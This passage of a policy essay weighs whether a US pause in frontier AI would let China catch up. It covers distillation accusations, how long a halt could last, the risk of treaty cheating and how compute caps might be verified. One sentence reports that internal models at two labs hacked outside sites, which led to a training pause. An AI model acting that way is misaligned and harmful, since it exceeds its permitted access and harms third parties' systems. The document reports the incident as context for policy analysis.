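How quickly this would happen is less certain. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that China has enough skilled engineers to build very powerful systems but lacks scale, and that Washington cannot keep more computing power from it indefinitely. Chinese companies may also depend on American progress. American officials accuse Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and says the practice is widespread in both countries. If the accusation is true, an American halt would also slow some Chinese work, because there would be no newer American models to learn from.

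The length of the halt matters too. If American companies were eight months ahead, they could stop for six months and still be ahead, even if Chinese companies carried on at full speed. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in July 2026 after their internal models had hacked outside sites, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. For a halt of several years, the claim about China is probably right unless China stops as well.

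The record gives much less support to the claim that China would refuse a mutual agreement. No government is known to have offered China a reciprocal, verifiable limit on frontier AI, so it has never refused one. The United States has publicly rejected the idea. Xi's statements commit him to very little, but they would make an outright refusal embarrassing. The Chinese state could also restrain its companies. In October it required them to start registering transfers of advanced AI technology abroad on the same day it published the draft rules.

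The more serious worry is cheating. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which recommends talks without a signed agreement, describes two ways agreements between great powers fail. A country may leave openly and build freely while its former partners remain constrained, as Japan did after the Washington Naval Treaty, or stay in and secretly defect, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. R Street thinks AI invites both, since breaches take few resources and are hard to detect. The Soviet case is a warning about unverified treaties in particular, because the convention had no inspectors.

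Verification would be difficult even if both sides were sincere. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. Governments can count some of its ingredients, however, such as the most advanced chips and the electricity that large data centres use. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) suggests asking what inspectors must observe, who must reveal it, what else they would learn, and whether they would detect a breach in time. For a cap on the computing power used to train a model, the answers might be these:

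- Inspectors would have to observe how many advanced chips a data centre has and how long it uses them for a single training run.
- Data centre operators would have to reveal it, including Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.
- Inspectors might also learn about customers, military projects or training methods. Some Chinese commentators already suspect that sharing safety data is a trick to obtain China's technology, according to *MAD problem*.
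- A training run that takes months would leave time to act. But if better methods let a company reach the same capability with a tenth of the computing power, inspectors might not notice anything unusual.

Inspecting how a laboratory uses a finished model would be harder still, because copies can run on ordinary rented servers. The party also wants to keep foreigners out of strategic industries, and American companies and agencies would be almost as reluctant to let Chinese inspectors in. China would also want assurance that it was not being frozen in second place, which a single cap for everyone might provide more easily than a halt at each country's current level. Inspectors could confirm that both governments were keeping a bargain, but the War on the Rocks article warns that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint".
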